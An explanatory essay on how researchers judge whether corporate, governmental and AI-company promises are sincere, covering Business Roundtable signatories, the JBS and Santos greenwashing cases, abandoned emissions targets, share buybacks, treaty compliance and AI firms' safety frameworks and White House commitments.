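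The experiments usually concern small personal plans. In *Can Reality Monitoring Criteria Distinguish Between True and False Intentions?* (Mac Giolla, Ask and colleagues, 2019), 50 people described a trip they were going to take and 50 described one they only claimed to be taking. Calderon (2019) had 151 people form a real or a false intention to fetch objects from an office. Results across the field conflict. At a British airport, passengers who lied about the purpose of their journey gave as much detail as honest passengers, but their accounts were less plausible. Researchers found the same pattern among soldiers and police officers. In another experiment, true travel plans contained more detail about places and times than false ones. Calderon counted about thirty studies. Some had promising findings, but the field still lacked a rigorous theory.

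This is too little evidence to call a chief executive a liar over a thin answer, but the questions are still useful. A retailer could ask who at a furniture maker worked out the cost of its pledge, which mills they approached, and what they decided against. Dunmore's chief executive would have had no answers, and the retailer would have learned that there was no plan.

A plan is better evidence that people intend to do something than that they will succeed. Darby notes, in a doctoral thesis on how people imagine their futures, that people's plans are only weakly related to what they do. Details seem to help, since students in one small experiment were more likely to carry out activities if they had specified a time and place.

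### The Business Roundtable's statement

The Business Roundtable is an association of the chief executives of large American companies. Its August 2019 statement committed the 181 signatories to lead their companies "for the benefit of all stakeholders", including employees, customers, suppliers and communities. The Roundtable announced this as a move away from its 1997 statement, which had said that the "paramount duty" of managers and boards was to stockholders.

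A company's board normally approves any major change of strategy. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, asked the press offices of 173 signatory companies who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 companies that gave a clear answer, 47 said the chief executive had approved it without a board vote, and one said the board had approved it.

*Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2022) examined documents from 128 companies over the two years after they signed the statement. In that time, 105 of the companies updated their governance guidelines, which state what directors should aim for. Only nine changed the language about the company's purpose, and 57 kept wording that put shareholders first. Apple updated its guidelines on the first anniversary of the statement and kept a sentence about serving shareholders'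 long-term interests. The companies commonly paid directors partly in stock, and Bebchuk and Tallarita found none that tied directors' pay to the welfare of any group other than shareholders.

Shareholders at 26 of the companies submitted 42 proposals about implementing the statement. All 26 companies opposed them. None accepted that the statement required changes, and 17 said they already followed its principles. JPMorgan Chase, whose chief executive chaired the Roundtable when it issued the statement, wrote that there was "virtually no difference" between those principles and its own.

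The Roundtable's president, Joshua Bolten, gave the same explanation for the missing board votes. He told the *Financial Times* that most signatories believed they were already trying to run their companies that way, "so why would they need to get board approval?" Bebchuk and Tallarita reply that this concedes their point, because it means the signatories didn't expect the statement to change much. They conclude that the statement was mostly for show.

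Whether the Roundtable's statement was also insincere depends on what the chief executives promised. A furniture maker that has bought only certified timber for ten years can sincerely promise to continue without a new budget or rule. If the signatories promised only to carry on, and believed they were already treating everyone well, the lack of a plan isn't evidence of insincerity. In that case, though, anyone who believed the Roundtable's talk of a new direction had a false impression from the start. The statement is too vague to show which promise the signatories made, because they spoke of paying employees "fairly" without saying whether that meant paying them more.

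The evidence has other limits. Companies that said they were already complying were often trying to persuade a regulator or their shareholders that a proposal was unnecessary, so they had a reason to play down what they had signed. Governance documents also don't show how a company treats its staff, since it could raise wages without amending its guidelines. Bebchuk and Tallarita make a strong case that few signatories planned to change anything, but a weaker case that the signatories deceived anyone on purpose.

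### JBS and the missing calculation

Investigators with legal powers can look for a plan more directly. JBS, the world's largest beef producer, told consumers that it would reach "net zero" greenhouse gas emissions by 2040, meaning it would cut its emissions and offset whatever remained. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued its American subsidiary in February 2024, alleging that it had no viable plan. According to *JBS Settles NY AG Greenwashing Suit for $1.1 Million*, an account of the case by the law firm Kelley Drye, James's investigation found that JBS had not calculated its total emissions, developed a plan or determined whether the target was technologically or economically feasible. It also found that JBS was planning to increase production, which would increase its emissions.

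If this is accurate, JBS looked much like Dunmore, except that it also had a plan that conflicted with its promise. But no court decided whether it was accurate. Venable's *New York AG Secures $1.1 Million Settlement with JBS Over Greenwashing* reports that a judge dismissed the complaint in January 2025 but allowed James to amend it. The two sides settled that November, and JBS agreed to pay $1.1 million to support climate-friendly farming in New York. It also agreed to send the attorney general compliance reports for three years, according to WLJ's *JBS settles for $1.1M over greenwashing* (2025).

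The settlement also changed the promise. Food Dive, a trade publication, reported that JBS must call net zero by 2040 a "goal" and not a "commitment" or "pledge". It must also explain what steps it is taking whenever it tells consumers it is taking action. That makes its advertising more honest, but people who wanted JBS to have a plan got a weaker promise.

### Santos and reasonable grounds

In December 2020 Santos, an Australian gas producer, told investors it would cut emissions from its own operations by 26 to 30 percent by 2030 and reach net zero by 2040. The Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility, a shareholder group, sued it for misleading investors. Under Australian law, a statement about the future is misleading if the speaker had no reasonable grounds for making it. If the speaker produces no evidence of such grounds, the court assumes there were none.

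In *Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility v Santos Limited* (Markovic, 2026), Santos argued that it had claimed only to have a target and a strategy for pursuing it, which at most expressed its present intention. The judge rejected this because the company had also told people where it expected its emissions to be in 2040. She added that the distinction made little practical difference. Santos accepted that announcing the targets implied it had reasonable grounds for them, so the main question was whether it did.

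Santos showed that it did, and the judge, Markovic, dismissed every claim. Santos had set up a team to work on cleaner energy in 2017, three years before the announcement, and its board had approved the targets. A named manager was running a project to capture carbon dioxide at the Moomba gas field and store it underground, backed by engineering designs and economic models. The part of the plan that relied on making hydrogen from gas was more doubtful, and the ACCR called it almost pure speculation. Ashurst's *Federal Court sets the standard for corporate climate commitments* reports that Markovic disagreed, because Santos had market studies and years of internal work to support it and hadn't "plucked figures out of the air".

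The evidence on pay was less favorable to Santos. On the day the company published its climate report, its head of public affairs and sustainability emailed the general counsel about the scorecards used to judge performance. Emissions counted for 5 percent, far less than cost and production. She wrote that the operating units were "openly resigned to sacrificing this 5%" because they couldn't achieve all three aims, and called her own team "somewhat toothless". Brett Woods, the executive responsible for the carbon capture projects, testified that he had never seen the email and that senior executives discussed emissions constantly. Markovic accepted his evidence. The email still suggests that some managers had little reason to put the promise ahead of production.

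Much depended on how strong a promise Santos had made. The company argued that reasonable investors would not have thought it was promising to reach net zero (Monash Lens, *Santos greenwashing case*). Markovic's reading was similar. She describes the target as a prediction of what Santos "can do if markets, technologies and regulatory regimes emerge as anticipated" (quoted in Bednall, 2026, *Santos successfully defends ACCR greenwashing allegations*). A company needs much less evidence to support that claim than to support "we will reach net zero by 2040".

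Unlike the law of promissory fraud, the reasonable-grounds standard therefore concerns the basis for a promise, whatever the intention behind it. Marsili's mechanic and Dunmore would both fail, because neither had a good reason to expect to succeed. Pryce is a harder case. Suppose it had commissioned a careful study showing that certified timber was affordable, and its directors had still decided to do nothing. The study would support a claim that Pryce could meet the target, but not a claim that it would. To show that the study didn't support the second claim, the retailer would again need to know about the directors' decision.

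The standard helps outsiders most by forcing the company to disclose its records. The ACCR didn't have to prove what anyone at Santos was thinking, but the trial still produced internal emails, design documents and hours of cross-examination. Lawmakers can also require companies to show their plan in advance, as the European Union now does for some environmental claims.

### Staged plans and unfinished ones

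Judging sincerity by whether an organization has a plan can mislead in both directions. Suppose again that 70 of the 100 furniture makers are sincere, and that a year after the pledge, 80 percent of the sincere makers and 20 percent of the insincere ones have budgeted for certified wood. That leaves 14 sincere makers and 24 insincere ones without a budget. A missing budget has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4, and raises the probability of insincerity from 30 to 63 percent. A maker with a budget is only 10 percent likely to be insincere.

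If retailers start asking to see the budgets, and 60 percent of the insincere makers draw one up, the probability that a maker with a budget is insincere rises to 24 percent. A missing budget then raises the probability only to 46 percent. Budgets are easy to fake because they cost nothing until someone spends the money. Signed contracts with certified mills are harder to fake, and so is a record of profitable orders that a maker turned down because of its pledge.

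A plan that existed before the promise, like much of the work at Santos, is also good evidence of what the company intended at the time. If the company produced a plan only after a journalist asked for one, the plan may show that the company has begun to take an insincere promise seriously.

A company can sincerely make a promise before it knows how to keep it, so it would be a mistake to condemn it for that alone. A furniture maker might promise to stop using a toxic glue within ten years, before anyone has invented a substitute. Bratman's account of partial plans allows for this, but the maker has to treat the lack of a substitute as a problem to solve. In the first year, an outsider should look for a research budget, someone in charge of the search and a date for choosing between possible substitutes.

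These cases also suggest that uncertainty about the future can excuse some gaps in a company's plan but not others. Santos could not have known in 2020 whether there would be a market for its hydrogen in 2040. JBS needed no new technology to add up its existing emissions, but according to the attorney general, it hadn't done so.

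## How do researchers separate bad faith from changed circumstances?

A company that breaks a promise usually blames something that happened after it made the promise. Hallam and Pryce both blamed the price of certified wood, but only Hallam was telling the truth. A researcher who cannot read either company's minutes can still compare how similar companies behave when the price doubles and when it doesn't.

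Bayes' rule shows where such information fits in. Take the 100 furniture makers again, of whom 30 are insincere. Suppose 90 percent of the insincere makers eventually break the pledge and that, in ordinary conditions, 30 percent of the sincere ones do too (a slightly easier target than in the earlier example, where 40 percent failed). Then 27 insincere makers and 21 sincere ones break it, and the probability that a maker who broke it was insincere is 27/48, or 56 percent. The retailer also learns that this maker had no budget for certified wood a year after pledging, which is four times as common among insincere makers. It is easiest to multiply the odds:

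(30/70) × (0.9/0.3) × 4 = 5.1

Odds of 5.1 to 1 correspond to a probability of 84 percent.

This calculation treats the two signs as independent, but sincere pledge makers without a budget are surely more likely to fail than those with one. Perhaps 60 percent of the 14 sincere makers without a budget break the pledge, compared with perhaps 95 percent of the 24 insincere ones. The probability that a maker who had no budget and broke the pledge was insincere is then 22.8/(22.8 + 8.4), or 73 percent.

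The answer also depends on how many of the organizations were insincere when they made their commitments, which hardly anyone knows. The table again treats the signs as independent.

| Insincere at the start | After a broken pledge | After a broken pledge and a missing budget |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 14 percent | 39 percent |
| 10 percent | 25 percent | 57 percent |
| 30 percent | 56 percent | 84 percent |
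| 50 percent | 75 percent | 92 percent |

A trusting customer might start out thinking there is a 5 percent chance that the maker lied, while a cynic might start at 50 percent. Both can reason correctly from the same two facts and still disagree about whether the maker probably lied.

Researchers can't determine the starting share of insincere makers just by counting broken pledges. Of the 100 makers, 48 might break their pledges if 30 were insincere, as above, if only 10 were insincere and the sincere ones failed 43 percent of the time, or if all 100 were sincere and the target was hard.

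When changed circumstances make sincere makers fail more often, a broken pledge is weaker evidence of insincerity. If the price of certified wood doubles and 80 percent of the sincere makers give up, a broken pledge multiplies the odds of insincerity by only 0.9/0.8, and the probability rises from 30 to 33 percent. In a calm year, the same broken pledge raised it to 56 percent. Researchers therefore need to know how often sincere promisers fail in given conditions. They can't identify the sincere ones directly, so they look for comparisons that would have different results if circumstances fully explained the broken promises.

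### Climate targets that disappeared

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, examined 1,041 companies whose targets for cutting emissions ended in 2020. The companies had reported these targets to CDP, an organization that collects environmental data from businesses. The targets had run for more than three years and covered most of the emissions from the company's own operations or from the energy it bought. Of these companies, 633 reported that they had achieved their targets and 88 reported that they had failed. The other 320 stopped mentioning their targets without reporting the outcome, although they continued to report other information to CDP.

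Some companies whose targets disappeared seem to have dropped them quietly when failure began to look likely, while others replaced them with more ambitious targets for a later year. If a company had promised to cut its total emissions, rather than just its emissions per unit of output, the researchers could work out the result from the emissions it reported for 2020. They found that 63.2 percent of these companies would have missed their targets. If the same share held for all 320 companies whose targets disappeared, about 290 of the 1,041 companies, or 28 percent, missed their targets, though only 8.5 percent reported a failure.

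Only 15 percent of the companies that stopped reporting on their emissions targets did so in 2020, when they could have blamed the pandemic. Most had stopped earlier, and they were more likely than the successful companies to have been behind schedule in the years before. Lockdowns also reduced many companies' emissions, which should have made the targets easier to hit. Excessive ambition doesn't explain the failures either, because the companies that failed had not set harder targets than the ones that succeeded.

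Timing therefore rules out one excuse that all of these companies could have shared, but not excuses specific to one company, such as a merger in 2017 or a new technology that didn't work. The 320 would include a company that set a target in 2012, spent heavily on it and gave up in 2018, as well as a company that had never meant to do anything.

Targets disappeared more often in countries that require companies to disclose environmental information (34 percent) than elsewhere (22 percent). Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under pressure to meet a target may find it less damaging to let the target disappear than to miss it. If so, those companies were hiding their failure, which is a kind of dishonesty but does not show what they intended when they set the target.

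The researchers also tested whether companies were rewarded for announcing targets or punished for missing them. After announcing a target, companies received better scores from agencies that rate environmental performance and more favorable media coverage. To look for punishment, the researchers used a difference-in-differences design. They compared how outcomes changed after the results came out for companies that failed and for those that succeeded, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally. The failures brought no significant loss of ratings, no worse coverage, no rise in shareholder proposals about the environment, and no reaction in share prices.

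Few people noticed the failures. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that failed, and only 26 of these reports acknowledged the failure. The media covered three of the failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, all of which had admitted them. In the days around the news articles, Kraft Heinz's shares fell by almost 6 percent relative to the market and FedEx's by about 4 percent. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that admitting a failure can hurt a company.

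Sincere and insincere companies alike were rewarded for setting emissions targets and not penalized for missing them. This justifies a higher starting estimate of how many companies were insincere, but it doesn't show which ones were. In the Trellis article *The consequences of missing emissions targets?*, the sustainability expert Alison Taylor says that people in the field sometimes privately call such targets "stealth marketing". (The article also swaps the numbers of companies that achieved and missed their targets.) Jiang and colleagues also found that companies that began setting targets later tended to have worse environmental records. They suggest that some of these companies saw that nobody was enforcing targets and made promises they didn't mean to keep, but the same pattern would appear if polluters had finally decided to improve.

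Investors may be better than the rating agencies at judging which promises are serious. In a larger study, *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025), the same researchers used a language model to find 2,417 target announcements in news headlines. Over the five days around an announcement, the company's share price fell an average of 0.235 percent relative to what market movements would predict. It fell further if an outside firm had checked the company's emissions figures or if the company had been publishing them for a long time. The companies whose shares fell furthest later made larger cuts in their emissions intensity, even when the researchers compared each company with three similar ones that had not announced a target. Investors probably expected these companies to spend the money needed to meet their targets.

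A share price on the day of the promise can't be adjusted in hindsight, as an excuse can, and here it gave some indication of which companies would follow through. That indication probably came from what investors already knew about each company, since any company can announce a target. If the price doesn't move, investors may think the company is bluffing, but they may also have expected the target or believe that the cuts will be cheap. An average fall of a quarter of one percent is also far too small to prove that any one company acted in bad faith.

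### Share buybacks that never happened

A company's promise to buy back a stated number of its own shares is easier to study than a promise about emissions, which depend on many things the company doesn't control. When a company announces a buyback, investors often conclude that the managers think the shares are cheap, and the price typically jumps by 2 or 3 percent. Yet most of these programs don't oblige the company to buy anything. *The Effect of Mandatory Disclosure on Open-Market Stock Repurchases* (Simkovic, 2009) describes the announcement as giving the company an option to buy, similar to Leona's contract with Donald.

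For *Stock Repurchases And False Signals*, Baker, Veit and Powell surveyed 218 finance executives at companies that had announced buybacks in 1998 or 1999. About 78 percent said that announcing a number of shares while intending to buy fewer sends the market a false signal, and 64 percent called it unethical. But 39 percent said that companies commonly do it. That figure reflects the executives' beliefs about business in general, so it isn't an estimate of how many buybacks are insincere.

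Most companies buy most of the shares they announce they will repurchase. Stephens and Weisbach (1998), in *Actual Share Reacquisitions in Open-Market Repurchase Programs*, studied 450 programs from the 1980s and found that companies bought an average of 74 to 82 percent of the announced number within three years. However, Simkovic reports their estimate that 10 percent of companies bought less than 5 percent of what they had announced, and cites a later study in which 27 percent had bought nothing after four years.

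A company can have innocent reasons for buying back fewer shares than it announced. Among the executives surveyed by Baker and colleagues whose companies had fallen short, some were still buying and others had needed the money elsewhere. Some said buying was no longer attractive because the share price had risen. Others said they had always meant the announced number as a maximum, although fewer than 5 percent of the announcements the researchers checked in the *Wall Street Journal* had described it as one.

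A rising share price is an awkward excuse for not completing a buyback, because the announcement itself tends to raise the price. In SMU's *Why Do Some Firms Announce Stock Buybacks But Not Follow Through?* (2015), the finance researcher Jacobsen describes a theory in which neglected companies can announce a buyback to draw attention to their undervalued shares. Popular companies can't attract any more attention, so they have to buy the shares to be believed. The neglected company isn't misleading investors about its value. But if it plans from the start to buy only if the announcement fails to lift the price, its promise has an undisclosed condition, and it expects the announcement itself to release it from buying.

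After the stock market crash of October 1987, many companies announced large buybacks to reassure investors. According to Simkovic, many of them then told credit rating agencies, which worry when a company spends its cash, that they did not intend to carry the buybacks out. This is direct evidence of what the companies intended, and because they said it at about the time of the promise, later events can't explain the contradiction. Researchers usually exclude these months from their samples as atypical, which is sensible for measuring ordinary buybacks but removes some of the clearest cases of insincerity.

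### Which companies fail to follow through?

If bad luck explained all the unfinished buybacks, they should be spread roughly at random among companies, after controlling for factors such as cash and debt. Westphal and Zajac tested this in *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001), using data on 412 large American companies from 1985 to 1991. For each year, they divided the number of shares a company bought by the number it could still buy under its program.

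The researchers expected chief executives to resist buybacks because they can't spend cash that has gone to shareholders. So they built an index of the chief executive's power over the board, based on how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors, how many directors had joined after the chief executive took office, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. They also recorded which companies shared a director with a company that had announced a buyback and not carried it out, or had adopted an executive pay plan and never used it.

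Companies with more powerful chief executives bought back fewer of the shares they had said they would. So did companies connected through their directors to others that hadn't followed through, and the connection mattered more where the chief executive was powerful. Companies that had left pay plans unused in the past also bought back less. Westphal and Zajac conclude that executives learn from experience and from each other that they can announce a policy without carrying it out.

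Only companies that announce a buyback can fail to complete it. If companies with powerful chief executives are also unusually likely to announce one, a study of the announcers alone could give a misleading picture of companies in general. Westphal and Zajac used a Heckman selection model to correct for this. They first estimated, from all the companies, how likely each one was to announce, then included that estimate when explaining how much the announcers bought.

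The researchers answer the bad-luck explanation persuasively. They grant that a price war or a lawsuit could stop any buyback, and that nobody could list every such event. But there is no reason to expect random events to be more common at companies whose directors sit on particular boards, so a critic would have to find a misfortune that follows the same board connections. Companies that share directors might share some troubles, though the researchers allowed for differences between industries.

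The pattern is also fairly weak. In an average year, companies bought 9 percent of the shares available under their programs. By the study's estimates, a company bought about 2 percentage points less if the companies it shared directors with had bought none of their announced shares than if they had bought all of them. Having a distinctly powerful chief executive rather than an average one lowered purchases by less than half a percentage point. The results therefore show that luck alone doesn't explain unfinished buybacks, but not that politics explains most of them.

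Westphal and Zajac's findings don't show when the executives decided not to follow through. They updated their measures of power and connections every year, so a chief executive who gained control of the board in the third year of a program would count as powerful from then on. That executive may have been sincere in the first year and later found the promise easy to drop, so the study is better evidence of decoupling than of insincerity.

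### Companies under pressure

Another approach is to pick out the companies with the strongest motive to mislead and see whether they behave differently. Chan, Ikenberry and colleagues (2006) did this in *Share Repurchases as a Tool to Mislead Investors*, using 7,725 buybacks announced in the United States between 1980 and 2000. They write that intentions are not observable, so they use aggressive accounting as a stand-in.

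A company's reported earnings consist of the cash it took in plus adjustments called accruals, such as sales that customers haven't yet paid for. A growing business usually has more of these. The researchers estimated how large the adjustments should be for a company with given sales growth and equipment in its industry, and treated the rest as the managers' choice. They looked at the 20% of companies with the largest unexplained adjustments, reasoning that managers who exaggerate earnings may also be willing to make a misleading buyback announcement.

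These managers were clearly under pressure, with sales falling and their companies' shares down 11.5 percent over the previous year. Their chief executives had also been cashing in stock options at almost twice the rate of chief executives at the companies with the most cautious accounts, which suggests they did not think the shares were undervalued.

Investors could not tell the two groups apart at first, and share prices rose by slightly more than 2 percent after announcements by either. Over the next four years, the cautious companies' shares outperformed those of similar companies by 37 percent, while the aggressive companies' shares did not do significantly better than average. In the first year, the aggressive companies bought about 54 percent of the shares they had announced, compared with 58 to 60 percent for companies generally. The gap in purchases remained after the researchers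 allowed for cash and other financial differences, so a shortage of money doesn't seem to explain it.

Chan and colleagues also considered whether the managers sincerely believed the company was worth more than it was. Such managers should have bought more shares, not fewer, and held on to their options.

A small share of insincere companies could produce this gap. Suppose that honest companies buy 59 percent of their announced shares in the first year whatever their accounts look like, and insincere ones buy nothing. The average for companies with aggressive accounts would then fall to 54 percent if roughly one in twelve of them were insincere, beyond whatever share is insincere in the comparison group. That is too few to treat aggressive accounts as proof of a false promise. The researchers seem to have reached a similar view. The published version, *Share repurchases as a potential tool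 to mislead investors* (Chan, Ikenberry and colleagues, 2010), added "potential" to the title and concluded that only a limited number of managers may have used buybacks to mislead.

The most practical of the buyback studies examines what happens when outsiders can check whether companies follow through. Until 2004, American companies did not have to disclose how many of their own shares they had bought back. A new rule then required quarterly disclosure. Simkovic followed 365 programs announced in 2004 and found that after 20 months, companies had completed an average of 80.3 percent of the purchases, compared with 62.6 percent before the rule.

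A reporting rule gives a company no extra money, so if outside events had caused all the earlier shortfalls, the rule should not have affected completion rates. The comparison is imperfect because Simkovic had exact figures, while earlier researchers had to estimate purchases indirectly, and because 2004 may have been a good year for buybacks. But one of the two earlier studies found a lower completion rate than Simkovic did, even though its method tends to overstate purchases.

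It is less clear what the rule changed. It may have pushed companies that had made half-hearted announcements to buy the shares, or it may have discouraged insincere companies from making announcements at all, leaving a more honest group. Either would raise the completion rate, and both may have happened. Political scientists have studied the same problem in another setting for two decades.

### Do treaties screen or constrain?

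Countries that join a treaty usually follow its terms more closely than countries that don't. This may be because the treaty constrains its members, making them do what they otherwise wouldn't. Or it may screen them, attracting mostly countries that would have complied anyway.

Suppose that in a given year 60 percent of the countries outside a treaty do something it forbids, and 20 percent of its members do. To divide this 40-point gap between screening and constraint, a researcher needs to know how many members would have done it without the treaty. If 30 percent would have, screening accounts for 30 points and constraint for 10. If 55 percent would have, screening accounts for 5 points and constraint for 35. Nobody can observe what the members would have done, so the dispute is about how to estimate it.

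The best-known version of the dispute concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports, without the Fund's approval. Members had no deadline for accepting. In a 2000 study, the political scientist Beth Simmons found that members that had accepted were much less likely to impose restrictions, even after accounting for their economic circumstances, and argued that the legal commitment was one reason.

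Jana von Stein replied in 2005 with *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* She pointed out that the countries had chosen whether and when to accept. The Fund had also encouraged them to remove their restrictions first, as far as possible. Countries that accepted might therefore have been more committed to open payments than others in ways that don't show up in economic statistics. Von Stein built a statistical model, related to Westphal and Zajac's, that tries to account for hidden differences as well as visible ones. She found that the hidden differences mattered a good deal and that the legal commitment had little constraining power of its own.

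Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied to von Stein in the same journal issue. They agreed that selection was a problem but argued that evidence of screening doesn't disprove constraint, because a treaty can both screen countries and constrain them. They also objected that von Stein's model depended on strong assumptions about the hidden differences. They preferred matching, which pairs countries that joined with countries that looked similar but had not, and compares their behavior. After matching, they found an effect close to Simmons's original one.

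Each side's method has a weakness that the other's avoids. Matching compares members and nonmembers that are alike in wealth, trade and other measured traits, but researchers haven't measured political will. A selection model is meant to account for political will, but researchers have to assume a mathematical form for something nobody has observed, and a different form may give a different answer. Article VIII probably both attracted states that would have complied anyway and changed how members behaved, but researchers can't estimate how much each effect contributed without an assumption that readers have to take on trust.

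Joining an agreement is evidence of good intentions to the extent that the agreement screens, because countries that don't mean to comply tend to stay out. But to the extent that it constrains countries, they comply whatever they intended when they joined, so their compliance is weaker evidence of sincerity. A furniture maker that keeps its pledge because its contract with the retailer contains a heavy penalty may have started out like Pryce.

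Simmons's later book, *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), gives a more careful account of who joins and why. It distinguishes sincere ratifiers, who value what a treaty contains and expect to comply, from two groups whose formal commitments are misleading. "False negatives" broadly support the treaty but don't ratify it, perhaps because their legislature or legal system makes this difficult. "Strategic ratifiers" don't value the contents but join because other countries are joining and staying out would attract criticism. Their leaders may care more about praise today than about trouble later, when someone else may be in office.

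No government describes itself as a strategic ratifier, so Simmons looked for evidence of them in the timing of ratification. She found that governments were more likely to ratify human rights treaties when others in their region had. A country that ratifies just after its neighbors, with no change in its government or laws, looks more like a strategic ratifier than one that ratifies soon after becoming a democracy. This evidence is only suggestive, since neighbors can also persuade a country to ratify. The same caution applies when every company in an industry makes a pledge within a few months.

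If honest companies with careful lawyers refuse to sign a pledge that dishonest companies sign readily, the signatories will be disproportionately dishonest. A researcher who studied only the signatories would miss the honest companies that refused.

Simmons also found that human rights treaties tended to matter most in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships. People in these countries had something to gain from the treaty and some freedom to demand that their government comply. Some of these governments may have signed without intending to comply, and their own citizens then held them to it.

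### Testing an excuse on other companies

Researchers can test a company's excuse by checking what it implies about other companies. If the price of certified wood made Hallam and Pryce give up, it should also have caused trouble for other makers who bought the same wood, and much less for makers who didn't.

Suppose the price doubled in Europe, where Hallam and Pryce are based, but stayed the same in North America. Within a year, 60 percent of the European makers drop their pledges, compared with 25 percent of the North American ones. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 25 percent of the European makers would have quit without the price rise. So the price rise explains 35 of the 60 points, and roughly four in ten of the European makers who blamed it would have quit anyway. The retailer could check whether the groups were alike by comparing how many quit in each region before the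 price rose. It could also compare European makers of solid oak tables with European makers of steel desks, who buy hardly any wood. If the desk makers quit just as often, the price is probably a pretext.

Even this would not show that four in ten were insincere. Some North American makers quit for sincere reasons of their own, and the calculation counts their European equivalents among those who would have quit anyway. The main comparisons differ in what they can establish.

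| Comparison | What it can identify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Timing: did the company quit before or after the event it blames? | Whether the excuse could be true | Whether a company that quit afterward had ever meant to perform |
| Common shock: did companies that escaped the event also quit? | How many broken promises the event caused | Which companies those were |
| Similar promisers: what did companies with the same costs and cash do? | Whether a company did worse than its circumstances explain | Whether bad faith or an unmeasured difference was the reason |
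| Selection correction: who chose to promise in the first place? | How far a pattern reflects who joined and not what the promise did | Anything that depends on the assumptions about hidden motives |

Pryce would pass most of these tests. It quit in the region where the price had doubled, after the increase and at the same time as many honest companies. The European figures might even help its case by showing that its excuse was a good one.

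But the price rise cannot explain what Pryce failed to do before it happened. Suppose that by 2023, while certified wood was still cheap, 90 percent of the sincere makers had signed at least one contract with a certified mill, and only 15 percent of the insincere ones had. The lack of any contract has a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.1, or 8.5. The broken pledge itself now counts for almost nothing, since 80 percent of sincere makers also gave up when the price doubled. The odds that Pryce was insincere are

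(30/70) × (0.9/0.8) × 8.5 = 4.1

which is a probability of 80 percent, nearly all of it from evidence that was available a year before Pryce broke its promise.

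## Which safety commitments have AI companies kept?

Too few companies build the most capable AI models to produce statistics like those on buybacks and climate targets, so their promises have to be judged one at a time. The leading companies have mostly kept the promises they could meet by publishing something or by doing what their business already required. Their record is weaker on promises that might have forced them to stop.

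### What a safety framework contains

Many of these promises concern safety frameworks. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, list four elements of a framework:

- thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone build a biological weapon
- the safeguards the company will put in place at each threshold
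- a commitment to test models for these abilities
- plans for an emergency

The writer Holden Karnofsky uses the term "if-then commitments" for promises that a company will have a specific safeguard in place if its model has a specific capability. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework of such commitments in September 2023.

OpenAI's version is the Preparedness Framework. As the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) summarizes it, the framework tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model counts as "High" if it makes existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and as "Critical" if it opens up new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The process has four steps:

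1. OpenAI runs automated tests on a model, sometimes followed by deeper tests with experts.
2. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold.
3. If the model is High, OpenAI must add safeguards against misuse, theft and the model's own misbehavior. If it is Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has adequate safeguards.
4. The group recommends whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's leaders accept or reject its advice.

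A promise like this requires little of a company until a model gets close to a threshold, so a sincere company and an insincere one can behave the same way for a long time. The best evidence comes when the promise's condition may have been met. In May 2025, Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4 and could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a threshold for weapons. According to Zhang and colleagues, it turned on the stricter safeguards as a precaution, which made the model harder to steal and harder to trick into giving dangerous help. Anthropic could have treated the doubtful result as a reason to do nothing, so this is better evidence of sincerity than publishing the framework was. The episode shows that the company would add safeguards, but because it still released the model, it doesn't show that the company would hold back a product.

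### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find flaws, to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), and to report publicly on what their models can and can't do.

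*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the White House's own words. One question, for example, is whether the company takes steps to protect children. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every question, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement. A company has little reason to fear being caught breaking a promise when careful readers can't agree on whether it kept it.

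OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent, and the average was 53 percent. Scores also varied widely between promises.

| Promise | Average score | What explains it |
|---|---|---|
| **Mark AI-made audio and images** | 92 percent | Eight companies make no such models and passed automatically; the other eight averaged 84 percent |
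| **Reward outsiders who report flaws** | 34 percent | Eight companies scored zero |
| **Protect model weights** | 17 percent | Eleven companies scored zero |

All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which customers want to know anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models. Only Google and Inflection showed that they gave their trust and safety teams real authority. No company got credit for helping citizens understand the technology.

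A zero means the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment, but only one of the eight commitments included a promise to report publicly. How much a zero counts against a company depends on how likely it would have been to publicize keeping the commitment. Suppose 60 percent of the companies that guard their model weights well publish nothing about it, for fear of helping thieves, and 95 percent of those that guard them badly also publish nothing. Silence is then only about 1.6 times as common among the companies with poor security. Rewards for reporting flaws, however, work only if outsiders know about them. If 5 percent of the companies that offer rewards fail to advertise them, silence is 20 times as common among companies that offer none. The eight zeros for rewards are therefore probably real failures, while some of the eleven zeros for security may not be.

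Wang and colleagues also scored generously by giving credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organizations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

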